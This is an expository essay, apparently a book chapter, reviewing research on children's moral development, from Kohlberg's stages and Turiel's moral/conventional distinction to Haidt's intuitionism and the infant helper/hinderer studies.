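The stage depends on the child's reasons for answering yes or no. A stage 1 child can also approve of the theft, reasoning that Heinz won't be punished because he asked first and didn't take anything big. "It's against the law" can be a stage 1 or a stage 4 answer, depending on what the speaker thinks laws are for. The interviewer therefore keeps asking why, and also asks questions such as whether Heinz violated the druggist's rights and what sentence a judge should give him. Scorers compare each reason with examples in a manual,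 assign it to a stage, and combine the results from several dilemmas. A second person scores some of the interviews independently, and Crain reports that agreement between scorers has been high.

Kohlberg thought that children worked out these stages when a problem or an argument showed them that their current way of thinking was inadequate. For example, a boy who thinks that good motives justify anything may change his mind when somebody asks what would happen if everyone with a good motive stole. Kohlberg didn't think that the stages unfolded from the genes or that adults taught them one by one.

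### Twenty years of interviews

If the stages form a fixed sequence, nobody should skip one or go backwards. Researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly to check this. The first two studies of this kind gave ambiguous results, because some teenagers seemed to skip a stage and others seemed to regress. Kohlberg decided that his scoring relied too much on what people concluded and too little on how they reasoned, so he revised the manual and some of the definitions.

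Changing a measure because it gave the wrong results is a little suspicious, but Kohlberg's group sensibly developed the new manual using interviews with seven of the Chicago boys, then applied it to 51 others. Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues published the results in 1983. They had interviewed the boys every three or four years over a 20-year period. None of the 51 skipped a stage, and about 6 per cent showed signs of regressing. Four other long-term studies had similar results, though in two of them the rate of regression was as high as 15 per cent.

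*Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development* maintains that people never move down a stage, within the limits of the test's accuracy. Measurement error could plausibly explain a reversal rate of 6 per cent, but it is a less convincing explanation for 15 per cent. The interviews may also have missed some reversals, because they were three or four years apart, long enough for a boy to slip back and recover.

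The boys moved through the stages slowly. At ten, they used mainly stages 1 and 2, and from about fourteen mainly stage 3. Stage 4 became the most common only in their twenties and thirties. They also didn't move cleanly from one stage to the next. Across nine dilemmas, people reasoned at their main stage about two-thirds of the time, and Macmillan notes that someone capable of stage 4 reasoning may well use stage 2 to excuse breaking the law for personal gain. So "stage" may be too strong a word for what looks more like a gradual change in the mix of reasons people use.

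Attempts to speed up the process have had modest success. Moshe Blatt, a student of Kohlberg's, led weekly discussions of dilemmas with sixth-graders for twelve weeks, encouraging arguments one stage above those that most of the class used. More than half the students moved up a full stage. Later attempts usually produced gains of a third of a stage or less, but these were still larger than the gains in comparison groups without discussions. Students who said they found the discussions interesting changed most.

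Kohlberg himself came to think that discussion wasn't enough. In 1978 he conceded that a teacher must also be "a socializer, teaching value content and behavior" (quoted in Snarey and Samuelson, 2014, *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*). He had previously dismissed such teaching as indoctrination, but now accepted it as long as the students helped to make the rules.

### Beyond Chicago

A sequence found only in Chicago might just reflect how Americans bring up boys. In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found preconventional and conventional reasoning in nearly all of them. The stages also generally appeared in the same order where researchers had adapted the dilemmas to local life and interviewed people in their own language. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) reports that John Gibbs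 and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about these two levels in 2007, after comparing 75 studies from 23 countries.

How far people progress through the stages varies much more. In isolated villages, researchers rarely found an adult who reasoned beyond stage 3. Kohlberg suggested that care and trust work well enough among people who know each other, and that the need for impersonal laws becomes obvious only in cities. This explanation is reasonable, but a village elder with decades of experience settling disputes can still get the same score as a teenager in Chicago.

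Alternatively, the scoring manual may miss some mature reasoning. Snarey and Samuelson report that people outside the white American and Western groups that Kohlberg mostly had in mind use genuine ethical principles that the manual doesn't cover. Bentahila and colleagues similarly argue that Kohlberg studied the form of people's reasoning and neglected the values it starts from, such as the importance of harmony in many Asian societies. These objections apply most strongly to the upper stages and less to the claim that children begin by reasoning about punishment and simple exchange.

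### Rare stages, verbal skill and women's voices

The evidence for the upper stages is weak even in the United States. Few of the Chicago boys had reached stage 5 by the age of 36. Kohlberg and his colleagues couldn't find people who consistently reasoned at stage 6, and their interviews didn't separate it well from stage 5, so they stopped scoring it. Stage 6 remains only as a philosophical view about where moral thinking ought to end up. This matters little for a theory of how children acquire norms, since hardly any children get near these stages.

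Verbal skill is a more serious problem, because a scorer can count only the reasons a child puts into words. Burnyeat's learner, who knows that sharing is just but can't say why, would do badly in a Kohlberg interview. In *A longitudinal study of moral and ego development in young adults* (1984), women scored higher than men on moral judgement, but differences in verbal ability accounted for the gap. In children, some early studies using Piaget's stories found that more intelligent children gave more mature answers, while others found no relation. Schleifer's six-year-olds who judged by intention averaged 112 on verbal intelligence, against 108 for the rest, but the difference was not significant.

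James Rest's Defining Issues Test asks people to rate ready-made considerations, which reduces the need for eloquence. If the stages are real, the items should fall into the predicted order, and an early study found that they did. In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein repeated that study with 234 people in three age groups, including a more representative group of adults, and found no clear evidence of a specific order. However, Rest had earlier found that adolescents understood arguments from stages below their own but disliked them. They preferred the highest-stage argument they heard, sometimes without fully understanding it. They may have sensed it was better, or just thought it sounded cleverer.

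Carol Gilligan raised another objection in 1982. Kohlberg had built his stages from interviews with boys, and she argued that the stages favour justice and rights, which boys learn to value, over the care and responsibility that girls learn to value. Women would therefore score lower without reasoning any worse. Lawrence Walker's reviews found little difference between the sexes in scores, so she was wrong about that. She was partly right that men and women attend to different concerns. When Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde pooled the evidence in 2000, women appealed to care somewhat more than men did (by 0.28 of a standard deviation) and men appealed to justice slightly more than women did (by 0.19). The differences were clearest when people described dilemmas from their own lives. A story about theft presumably makes people think about property and law in a way that a quarrel between friends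 would not.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

The evidence so far concerns what people say about imaginary cases, but the father of the girl with the truck wants her to stop hitting. In the late 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody could catch them. Children who cheated in one situation were only slightly more likely to cheat in a different kind of situation, with correlations between different sorts of test typically about .2. Children's knowledge of moral rules did little to predict whether they would keep them. Utech notes that boys and girls did not differ in their knowledge of the rules or their readiness to break them.

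Behaviourists liked these results. If children learn honesty as a set of responses to particular situations, then a boy whose teacher has caught him copying should be honest in spelling tests but not necessarily at games. But the correlations are low partly because a single opportunity to cheat is a poor measure of honesty, just as one question is a poor measure of arithmetic. Later analyses that averaged several tests found more consistency. A thoughtful child may also act differently across situations because she thinks peeking during a party game is less serious than stealing money.

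A child can know a rule without having a good reason for it, so Kohlberg could still hope that stages would predict conduct better than knowledge of rules did. In 1980, Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies of moral reasoning and behaviour, and 57 of them found some positive relation. The results for honesty were much less consistent. Schleifer cites one study in which sixth-graders at higher stages resisted temptation better, and another in which seventh-graders' resistance was related to their intelligence but not to their stage. He suggests that more mature children may have cheated because they saw no good reason to obey a trivial rule. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test because it could explain either result.

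The relation is clearer where more is at stake. In one experiment, students at stages 5 and 6 were more likely than those at stages 3 and 4 to refuse an order to give another student increasingly strong electric shocks. In 2006, Geert Jan Stams and colleagues pooled 50 studies comparing young offenders with other young people and found that the offenders' moral judgement was about three-quarters of a standard deviation less mature. This is a large gap, but it doesn't show that better reasoning prevents crime, because spending months in custody could itself lead a boy to think about rules in terms of punishment.

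Even if moral reasoning and behaviour were strongly related, some people could reason well and behave badly. Blasi suggested that behaviour also depends on how much people feel the need to act consistently with their judgements. This fits Aristotle's view that choice and a firm character matter more than knowledge. If Haidt is right that people usually find their reasons after they have judged, the interviews may partly record something other than the reasoning that led to those judgements.

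### What a fixed order would show

The best argument from stages against conditioning is that children say things nobody taught them. One of Kohlberg's boys said that Heinz needn't steal the drug if he would rather marry someone younger and better-looking. The boy's parents are unlikely to have rewarded this opinion. If children copied adult judgements, their early judgements should sound like incomplete versions of what adults say, but stage 2 answers sound more like a different theory. The boys in Turiel's experiment also didn't readily take up arguments two stages above their own, even though an adult had just presented them.

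The order itself is weaker evidence. People generally learn simple things before complicated ones, however they learn them, and they have to know what a society is before they can worry about it breaking down, so stage 4 was unlikely to come before stage 1. A behaviourist can also point out that, as people age, the things they are rewarded for change in much the same way everywhere. Toddlers depend on adults who can punish them, older children swap favours, teenagers want their friends' approval, and adults need institutions that work. The stages might follow from these changes in reward, which would explain why they appear in so many countries.

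Kohlberg and the behaviourist agree that social life produces the sequence. Kohlberg thinks new experiences do this by presenting problems that the old way of thinking can't solve, whereas the behaviourist thinks they do it by rewarding new answers. If a man learned to think about law and institutions in a city and then moved back to a village where people admired loyalty and didn't care about institutions, Kohlberg would expect him to keep his understanding of what laws are for, while the behaviourist would expect him to gradually stop reasoning that way. Regression was rare in Chicago, which slightly favours Kohlberg, but presumably few of those men had moved anywhere that rewarded simpler reasoning.

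Even if Kohlberg is right, his stage 1 is as compatible with the mechanical reading as Piaget's account of early childhood is. It even implies that a young child will fail the permission test. If a teacher tells a five-year-old that hitting is allowed at her school, stage 1 predicts that the child will conclude hitting is no longer wrong there. Turiel eventually gave up this part of Kohlberg's account because young children kept rejecting that conclusion.

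## How children tell moral rules from conventions

To test Kohlberg's view that young children see all rules alike, Turiel needed a way to tell whether a four-year-old thinks an act is morally wrong or just against the rules. His method included a version of the permission test.

### Hitting and pyjamas

An interviewer tells a child about two misdeeds. In one story a boy hits a classmate, and in the other he comes to school in his pyjamas. The interviewer asks whether each act is all right, changes the circumstances, and finally asks for a reason. These answers are typical:

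| Question | Hitting | Pyjamas |
|---|---|---|
| Is it all right to do that? | No | No |
| What if the school had no rule against it? | Still wrong | All right |
| What if the teacher said it was all right? | Still wrong | All right |
| What about at a school in another country? | Still wrong | All right if they do that there |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts him | You're supposed to get dressed for school |

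The answers to the three middle questions are criterion judgments. If the child thinks the act is wrong everywhere, regardless of the rules or what the teacher says, the researchers count her judgment as moral. If she thinks it is wrong only where a rule or a teacher forbids it, they count it as conventional. They score her reasons separately. Harm, unfairness and rights count as moral reasons, while custom, good order, authority and the risk of punishment count as conventional ones. A child can therefore give a conventional reason for a moral judgment, for example by saying that hitting would be wrong even without a rule but explaining that the teacher would be cross.

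A child can give a criterion judgment with a yes or a no, which is an advantage over Kohlberg's interviews. Burnyeat's learner would do reasonably well at these judgments.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel took his criteria from philosophers. R. M. Hare had argued that moral judgements apply to everyone in similar circumstances, and Alan Gewirth had argued that nobody can escape a moral obligation by pointing to an institution's practices. Other philosophers disagreed, and Turiel did not try to settle the matter. The interview can show that a child puts hitting and pyjamas in different categories, but we need a further argument to call one of those categories "moral". The name matters less to the dispute about conditioning than whether a child's view of hitting depends on what adults allow.

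A more practical limitation is that the interview records what children say about imaginary cases. Researchers can't give a four-year-old real permission to hit somebody, but they can watch how children treat others who break rules. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* cites an experiment in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule, but not when it tried to opt out of a conventional one.

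### What children answer

Larry Nucci and Turiel (1978) watched real incidents in ten preschools and then questioned children who had seen them. Most said a moral offence would be wrong even if the school had no rule against it, but a breach of convention would be all right if there were no rule. Judith Smetana (1981) showed pictures of ten familiar misdeeds to 44 children aged between two and a half and nearly five. The children considered the moral misdeeds more serious than the conventional ones, and were more likely to say they would be wrong without a rule.

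To test an authority higher than a teacher, Nucci and Turiel (1993) asked Christian and Jewish children and teenagers from devout communities whether stealing would be right if God had commanded it. Most said that it would still be wrong, and some argued that a good God would never command it. They were much more willing to let God decide matters such as the day of worship. If they thought that wrong simply meant forbidden by the most powerful authority, they should have answered both questions the same way. Orthodox Jewish children's views of certain religious rules were harder to classify. They thought that no human authority could change these rules, which suggests a moral rule, but also that people of other faiths needn't follow them, which suggests a convention.

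*How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies in this tradition that credit preschoolers with some capacity for moral judgement. Yoo and Smetana (2022), in *Distinctions between moral and conventional judgments from early to middle childhood*, pooled 18 studies of 2,707 children, whose average age was about seven. They found a moderate overall difference between moral and conventional judgements. The difference was larger for criterion judgements, where it grew with age, than for judgements of how unacceptable an act was or how much punishment it deserved.

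This growth suggests that Turiel was right about four-year-olds but that Kohlberg may have been right about somewhat younger children. Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024), in *Development of Moral Cognition*, describe moral and conventional knowledge as emerging at the same time, with neither growing out of the other. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances from 2.5 to 3.5*, a study of 93 children in Munich, fits this less well. It reports that at two and a half, children's judgements of harming someone and of sorting objects incorrectly correlated at .78, so children who condemned one tended to condemn the other. A year later the correlation had fallen to .30. The children's early judgements about sorting also predicted their later judgements about harm. Perhaps toddlers start with a general sense that some things shouldn't be done and later separate moral rules from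 conventions, roughly as Kohlberg thought, but by three and a half rather than by nine or ten. The high early correlation could also arise because many two-year-olds give the same answer to every question.

Young children sometimes judge it wrong to break a convention even when an authority permits it. In a 1988 study, Marie Tisak and Turiel found that first- and second-graders thought it wrong to wear pyjamas to school whatever an authority said. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer (2020) offer an explanation, arguing that people think conventions can be changed only within limits set by other concerns, including moral ones. A school could replace its uniform with tracksuits, for example, but not with something that left the children freezing or humiliated. Similarly, a six-year-old who imagines the class laughing at a boy in pyjamas may think it wrong for him to wear them even if the teacher allows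 it. On this view, the child has noticed that a convention can protect someone, and isn't confusing convention with morality.

### From a victim's pain to a rule

Turiel argued in 1983 that children work out that hitting is wrong from what it does, rather than from what adults say. In his imagined example, a nursery child who wants a turn on the swing pushes another child off it and hits him. A girl who is watching connects the victim's pain with pain of her own, which she knows is unpleasant. She also considers why the attacker did it. She then imagines the same scene without the attack and decides that it would be better. She concludes, without being told, that people ought not to hit each other.

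Some experiments support at least the first part of this. *Mechanisms of Moral Development* (Rottman and Young) describes one in which Smetana told preschoolers about acts they had never heard of. The children judged an act as they judge moral offences when it made somebody cry, but mostly didn't when an adult had forbidden it and nobody was upset. Philip Zelazo and colleagues (1996) told children about unusual animals that felt pain when petted or pleasure when hit. The children said it was wrong to pet the first kind and all right to hit the second.

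Conditioning doesn't easily explain these results. Under conditioning, a child punished for hitting should be uneasy about hitting the strange animal too, since the act looks the same. But the children passed a good test of new cases, approving of hitting the animal and condemning an act that doesn't resemble hitting.

Smetana and colleagues reported in 2012 that rowdy, outgoing children grasp certain moral concepts early. Social domain theorists can explain this by saying that such children get into more fights and so see more crying. But these children also get told off more often, so a behaviourist could explain the finding too.

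The last step of Turiel's account is the weakest. The girl would prefer that the victim were unhurt, and she concludes that people ought not to hit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't follow. She would also prefer that a falling branch had missed the boy, but she doesn't think the branch did anything wrong. To reach a rule about what people may do, she needs a further premise, such as that people ought not to cause pain without a good reason, and Turiel doesn't say where she gets it. He also has her weigh the attacker's reason, but she must already know something about right and wrong to know that wanting a turn is a poor reason for pushing someone.

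Few people reach their moral views by strict deduction, and a constructivist could fairly object to expecting it of a child at a swing. But the constructivist account is supposed to explain how the child gets from a preference to a prohibition, and calling that step an informal inference doesn't explain it. Rival theories offer the obvious candidates for the missing premise. Edward Royzman and colleagues (2009) suggest that evolution has supplied it as a built-in prohibition, something like Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human even when ordered to. Another possibility is that adults supply it whenever they tell a child to stop.

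### Offences without victims

Turiel's mechanism can explain only why people morally condemn acts that hurt someone. If they also treat harmless acts as moral offences, they must have learned to do so in some other way. Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller (1987) argued that people in much of the world do treat harmless acts this way. They interviewed Hindus living around an old temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and Christians and Jews living near the University of Chicago. Both groups thought it morally wrong for a man to kick a sleeping dog. The Indians also considered it a moral offence for a son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father died, or for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either. The Indians treated hardly anything as mere convention.

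Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups disagreed about the facts. The Hindus believed that the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation. Anyone would object to a widow eating fish if they believed, as the Hindus did, that it is a "hot" food that arouses sexual desire and might lead her to sleep with someone, causing her husband's spirit great suffering.

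The reply preserves the claim that moral judgements concern harm, but it creates a problem for Turiel's account of how children form them. A child can see a boy crying under a swing, but someone has to tell her that a soul will fail to reach salvation. Even if her judgement rests on that harm, she has not derived it from her own experience in the way Turiel describes.

Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) tried to remove the disagreement about facts by writing stories in which nobody gets hurt. In one, a family eats its pet dog after a car has killed it. In another, a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. In a third, a man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks it and eats it. The researchers asked whether anyone was hurt, rather than assuming that people would find the acts harmless. They then asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether the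 act would be wrong in a country where everybody did it. They interviewed 360 people, half of them children of about ten to twelve, in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Recife and the wealthier, more westernized Porto Alegre.

People in Recife were more likely to treat the acts as moral offences than people in Philadelphia, and those in Porto Alegre came in between. Social class made a much bigger difference than city, and poorer people condemned the acts more in all three places. Among those who condemned an act, whether the story would bother them predicted their judgement better than whether they thought the act was harmful. Haidt concluded that Turiel's definition of morality described educated Westerners.

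Social domain theorists objected to the questions Haidt's team asked. They don't use punishment to identify moral judgements, because people punish breaches of convention too, and the team never asked whether an authority could permit the act. Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2014) proposed a different explanation for the effect of class. To say whether wearing pyjamas to work would still be wrong if everyone had agreed to allow it, a person has to imagine a society unlike her own, and they argued that some people are less inclined to do this. They found that people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say it would still be wrong. But they didn't compare richer and poorer people, so their suggestion that poverty impairs this kind of thinking remains a guess.

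Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues answered most of the objections in studies published in 2016 and 2020. Their stories included eating a dead pet, cleaning a toilet with the national flag and defecating in a Buddhist temple. The researchers asked participants whether anyone was harmed, then asked questions close to Turiel's. Many people who said that an act harmed nobody still thought it wrong, even if an authority allowed it and wherever it took place.

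Turiel had found something similar. In 1991, he, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb reported that many American students thought incest wrong in every country and regardless of the law, but explained this by appealing to nature, religion or custom rather than harm. By the usual scoring these were moral judgements, but Turiel and his colleagues reserved the word "moral" for clearer cases. That choice makes the claim that moral judgements concern harm, justice and rights partly true by definition. The narrower claim that children treat unprovoked harm as wrong independently of rules still stands, and neither Shweder nor Haidt gave much reason to doubt it.

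### Harm that authorities can permit

Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) gave a reason to doubt that people judge harmful acts wrong regardless of time and authority. They suspected that the usual results depended on schoolyard examples, so they asked adults about whipping, slavery and other harms that nursery children don't commit. People were readier to accept the whipping of a negligent sailor if it had happened centuries ago, and a teacher spanking a pupil if the principal allowed it. These acts hurt as much as hitting does, yet people's judgments of them seemed to vary with time and authority.

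Paulo Sousa and others have defended a version of Turiel's view in which people respond to whether a harm seems unjust. Whipping a sailor may look like lawful punishment on an old ship and like assault on a modern one, so changing the date may change whether people think it is unjust. In the standard stories, by contrast, the boy hits a classmate for no good reason. Jared Piazza and colleagues later found that people were more inclined to let rules settle the matter when a harmful act also brought benefits, as one would expect if they were asking whether the harm was justified. This defence seems fair, but it moves the theory away from pain itself. Children would have to learn which harms are unjust, and a victim's crying would not show them the difference.

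A result with children is harder to explain this way. Marjorie Rhodes and Lisa Chalik (2013) told three- to nine-year-olds about invented groups of people. The children thought it wrong to be mean to a member of one's own group whether or not there was a rule against it, but their objections to being mean to an outsider depended on the rules. A child who works out what is wrong from seeing distress should notice that outsiders get upset too. Perhaps the children assumed that the two groups were enemies, which would make the meanness seem more provoked. Even then, they were using ideas about who owes what to whom, which they couldn't get just from seeing someone upset.

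### Rules backed by feeling

Shaun Nichols thinks the distinction depends on emotion. In his account, children learn both moral and conventional rules from other people, but some forbidden acts also arouse strong feelings. Hitting does, for example, because people dislike seeing others suffer. People treat the rules against such acts as holding regardless of authority. A child learns these prohibitions from her parents, and her feelings give them their special standing, so she doesn't have to deduce them from her preferences. This is an advantage of Nichols's theory over Turiel's.

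Unlike Turiel's account, it also predicts that rules against disgusting acts will look moral in the interview even when nobody suffers. Nichols (2002) told people about Bill, who spits in his glass of water at a dinner party before drinking it, and asked whether this would be all right if the hosts had said that guests could spit in their drinks. People treated the spitting much more like hitting than like wearing pyjamas, though they explained their answers by saying it was disgusting. In a second experiment, people who were more easily disgusted were less willing to let the hosts decide.

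Nichols hadn't asked whether anyone suffered from watching Bill. When Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment in 2009 and did ask, 71 per cent said that Bill's act had affected the other guests for the worse. Those people were more likely to think the act wrong even if the hosts permitted it. The researchers then measured disgust two weeks before telling people about Bill, so that the story couldn't influence the measure. People's tendency to feel disgust no longer predicted whether they thought the act would be wrong under different rules, but their belief that it caused harm still did.

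This badly weakens Nichols's best evidence, but feelings may still matter in judgments about hitting, where harm and distress occur together. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* reports that children, like adults, have different physical reactions to moral and conventional offences, as both Turiel and Nichols would expect.

Studying people who feel little for others' suffering might help decide between the theories. In 1995, James Blair reported that ten imprisoned psychopaths did not distinguish moral from conventional offences, while ten other prisoners did. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) tested 109 offenders with a version of the interview that made it harder to answer just to impress the researchers, and found that overall psychopathy did not predict how well they distinguished the two. People can apparently know the difference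 without feeling much about it, at least as adults who have had decades to learn what others think.

### Four countries and a second set of rules

Most of these challenges rest wholly or partly on adults' answers. In *The Role of Culture in the Development of Prejudice and Moral Reasoning*, Yazdi (2022) asked 268 children aged five to ten in Canada, India, Iran and South Korea this question. Yazdi and colleagues published a version of the work as a journal article in 2026. Each child heard about three moral offences (hitting, name-calling and tearing up someone's drawing) and four breaches of convention, including putting shoes on the lunch table, wearing a bathing suit to school and calling a teacher by her first name. The table shows whether the children thought the conventional acts were more acceptable than the moral ones when the circumstances changed.

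| | In a faraway country | With no rule against it | If everyone did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | No | No |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes |
| Iran | Borderline | No | Borderline |

The Canadian children also rated the moral offences as clearly worse than the conventional ones, whereas the Iranian children rated the two kinds almost equally bad. On these results alone, the distinction seems to depend on culture.

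But the same act can mean different things in different places. In Iran, wearing a bathing suit to school could break the law. Korean children considered calling a teacher by first name far worse than the other breaches of convention, probably because they saw it as an insult to the teacher. Yazdi therefore consulted local residents and returned to Iran with new examples. These included conventions with no legal or religious force, such as not wearing house slippers to a party, and religious practices that people could break without legal penalty, such as not telling jokes during prayer. This time the 63 children, aged five to fourteen, considered breaches of the Iranian conventions less serious than moral offences, and more acceptable under every change of circumstances. They mostly said the moral offences were wrong because they caused injury, and the conventional ones because they showed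 disrespect or caused disorder.

Yazdi had an independent reason for choosing new examples, because the law and the mosque had plainly complicated the old ones. Without such a reason, replacing examples whenever the distinction fails to appear would make the distinction hard to disprove. However, the second group was also about two and a half years older on average. These children judged even the original conventional acts more acceptable than the moral ones when circumstances changed, which the first group had mostly failed to do. So age, or hearing a wider range of examples, may explain part of the improvement.

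The Iranian children rated breaking religious rules as just as bad as hitting or name-calling, and were even more likely to say that it should be illegal. Yet they thought it more acceptable in a faraway country, if there were no rule against it, or for a foreigner or a non-Muslim. These children therefore distinguish how bad an act seems from whether its wrongness depends on a rule.

### What adults' reactions could teach

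This separation bears on a simpler theory, that children learn the distinction from how adults react. Parents react more angrily to hitting than to untidiness. A child who learned only that hitting brings more trouble might treat it as a different kind of offence without ever thinking about the victim.

Adults react differently to moral offences and breaches of convention. In the preschools that Nucci and Turiel observed, both children and adults responded to moral offences, pointing out the harm. Mainly adults responded to breaches of convention, and they talked about rules and order. Dahl (2016), in *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, filmed 26 American families at home for two and a half hours when a child was 14 months old, and most of them again at 19 and 24 months. Mothers stepped in about ten times an hour. Of the 1,861 incidents,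 120 involved harm to others, 699 danger to the child, and 1,042 mess or other inconvenience.

| | Harm to others | Danger to the child | Mess or inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that were direct ("Don't hit") | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Interventions that used physical force | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| Incidents in which the mother tried distraction | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Incidents in which she compromised or gave in | 3% | 7% | 10% |
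| Incidents in which the child obeyed at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |

If the child became upset, mothers often softened their response to danger or mess, but seldom their response to hitting. They weren't just reacting to the risk of injury, because the dangers were on average more serious than the blows. The toddlers seem to have noticed, since they obeyed most readily about hitting. (Breaches of convention made up only 2 per cent of incidents, so Dahl left them out. The comparison is between hitting and untidiness, and says little about pyjamas.)

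Adults give a toddler plenty to learn from, but strictness alone would not teach her to tell moral rules from conventions. She would learn to rank all misdeeds on one scale of seriousness, with hitting near the top, but she would have no reason to think that hitting would still be wrong if her mother allowed it. If anything, permission should matter most for the act her mother is strictest about. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported some evidence for a single scale in 2002. When they matched moral and conventional offences for seriousness, children no longer told them apart. But the Iranian children did distinguish religious offences from moral ones that they considered equally bad. Yoo and Smetana's finding also counts against a single scale, because children distinguished moral from conventional offences more sharply in their criterion judgments than in their judgments of how bad the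 acts were.

Adults' explanations could teach the distinction better. The mothers in Dahl's study gave a reason in 41 per cent of incidents, about equally often for each kind. When they explained why a child shouldn't hurt someone, they mentioned the harm to the other person 63 per cent of the time. They talked about disorder or what the family was trying to do when the child made a mess. *Caregivers' Moral Reasoning Predicts Young Children's Aggressive, Prosocial, and Moral Development* reports a correlation between how caregivers reason about everyday offences and how their children develop, but the correlation can't show which comes first.

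This may also fill the gap in Turiel's account. A toddler who hits her sister hears her mother say "no" and her sister cry at the same moment. She learns from the "no" that people must not hit, and from the crying she learns why. She has to connect the rule with the pain, but she doesn't have to derive it from the pain. The children who approved of hitting the strange animal had evidently made that connection.

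When breaking a rule makes no one cry, adults have to supply the reason as well as the rule. Shweder and his colleagues described Hindu mothers who, while menstruating, warned their children not to touch them, saying they were polluted. Because the touch has no visible victim, the child's only sign that it is wrong is her mother's reaction.

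## Moral judgement without reasons in infants and adults

Jonathan Haidt thinks most moral learning is like that of the Hindu child whose mother warns her away, and that children seldom work out a rule as Turiel's girl does at the swing. He argued for intuitionism in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001). If he is right, the reasons children give in Kohlberg's and Turiel's interviews may be afterthoughts, and poor evidence of how they reached their judgements.

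### From feeling to justification

Suppose a woman hears that her neighbour has cooked and eaten his dead dog. In Haidt's model, she first has an intuition, a sense that the act is bad, without being aware of weighing any evidence. From this she judges that he did wrong. She looks for a reason only afterwards, usually because somebody asks, and she does so as a lawyer looks for arguments that suit a client. She might say, for example, that he could have caught something.

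Haidt calls the model social because other people play a large part in changing her mind. When she tells her husband about the dog, her reasons may persuade him, but Haidt thinks they do so by making him see the case differently, which gives him a new intuition. He may also change his mind simply because she disapproves and he likes to agree with her. His reactions can change her intuitions in the same ways. She could also change her mind alone, by reasoning past her feeling or by imagining the neighbour's side until she feels differently. Haidt thinks people other than philosophers rarely do either. Tamler Sommers, who interviewed him, traces this emphasis on emotion to David Hume.

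Haidt gave four arguments for the model. People evaluate almost everything automatically, and their reasoning is biased by what they want to believe. They readily invent explanations for actions that had other causes. Moral conduct is also more closely related to moral emotion than to reasoning skill. Most of the evidence came from adults.

Intuitionism combines the claims that moral judgement is fast, innate and insensitive to reasons. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a judgement can be fast without being innate or insensitive to reasons. A chess master, for example, sees a promising move in a second, but had to learn chess and will drop the move if you point out that it loses a rook.

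### Prepared feelings and the practice of virtue

In 2004, Haidt and Craig Joseph set out the developmental side of the theory. They proposed that evolution has prepared children to react to suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity. Later versions added loyalty to one's group. "Prepared" means that children acquire these reactions easily, not necessarily that they are born with them. Fear of snakes in monkeys is a comparable case. In 1989, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised monkeys a film of another monkey frightened by a snake, and the viewers became afraid of snakes. When the film was edited so that the monkey seemed frightened by flowers, the viewers did not become afraid of flowers.

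Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund explained in 2008 that culture then shapes these reactions, largely through example and daily practice. A child who leaves her shoes at the temple door and touches her elders' feet develops a feeling for purity and rank before anyone explains either. Haidt and his co-authors compare the result to Aristotle's idea of virtue. On their view, a kind person has learned, more by practice than by argument, to notice when someone needs help and to respond without deliberating.

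This is compatible with conditioning, since Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned by association, though they learned some associations much more easily than others. It also partly resembles Sherman's account, in which practice trains a person to notice what matters. A further question is whether perception trained this way can embody reasons.

The evidence from children is suggestive but thin. Haidt cited Yasuko Minoura's research on Japanese children whose families had moved to California. Those who lived there for several years between the ages of about nine and fifteen came to feel about friendship as Americans do. Those who arrived later learned how Americans behave but did not come to share their feelings. This suggests that culture shapes feelings most easily at a certain age, but the research concerns friendship more than right and wrong. The later arrivals had also spent longer in Japan,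 which could explain the difference.

In 2012, Joshua Rottman and Deborah Kelemen tried to create new moral objections in seven-year-olds. They told the children about aliens who did odd but harmless things on another planet. Children were more likely to call the acts wrong if the experimenters had made them feel disgusted and described the acts as unnatural. A child can evidently learn to object to a harmless act within minutes. But "it's unnatural" is a reason, even if a poor one, so the experiment doesn't show that feeling alone produced the judgements.

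### Helpers and hinderers on a hill

Some nativists make a stronger claim than Haidt's. Hamlin's *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (2013) argues for an innate moral core that stays essentially intact throughout life and limits the effect of later experience. Much of the evidence comes from showing infants short plays about helping.

The best-known of these plays appeared in Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom's *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). A wooden shape with large eyes tried to climb a hill and failed. Then either a helper shape pushed it up from behind or a hinderer shape pushed it back down. Infants watched these scenes until they lost interest. An experimenter then offered them two of the shapes and recorded which one they reached for. Some infants chose between the helper and the hinderer, while others chose between one of these and a neutral shape.

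| Choice | Six-month-olds | Ten-month-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Helper over hinderer | 12 of 12 | 14 of 16 |
| Helper over neutral shape | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Neutral shape over hinderer | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

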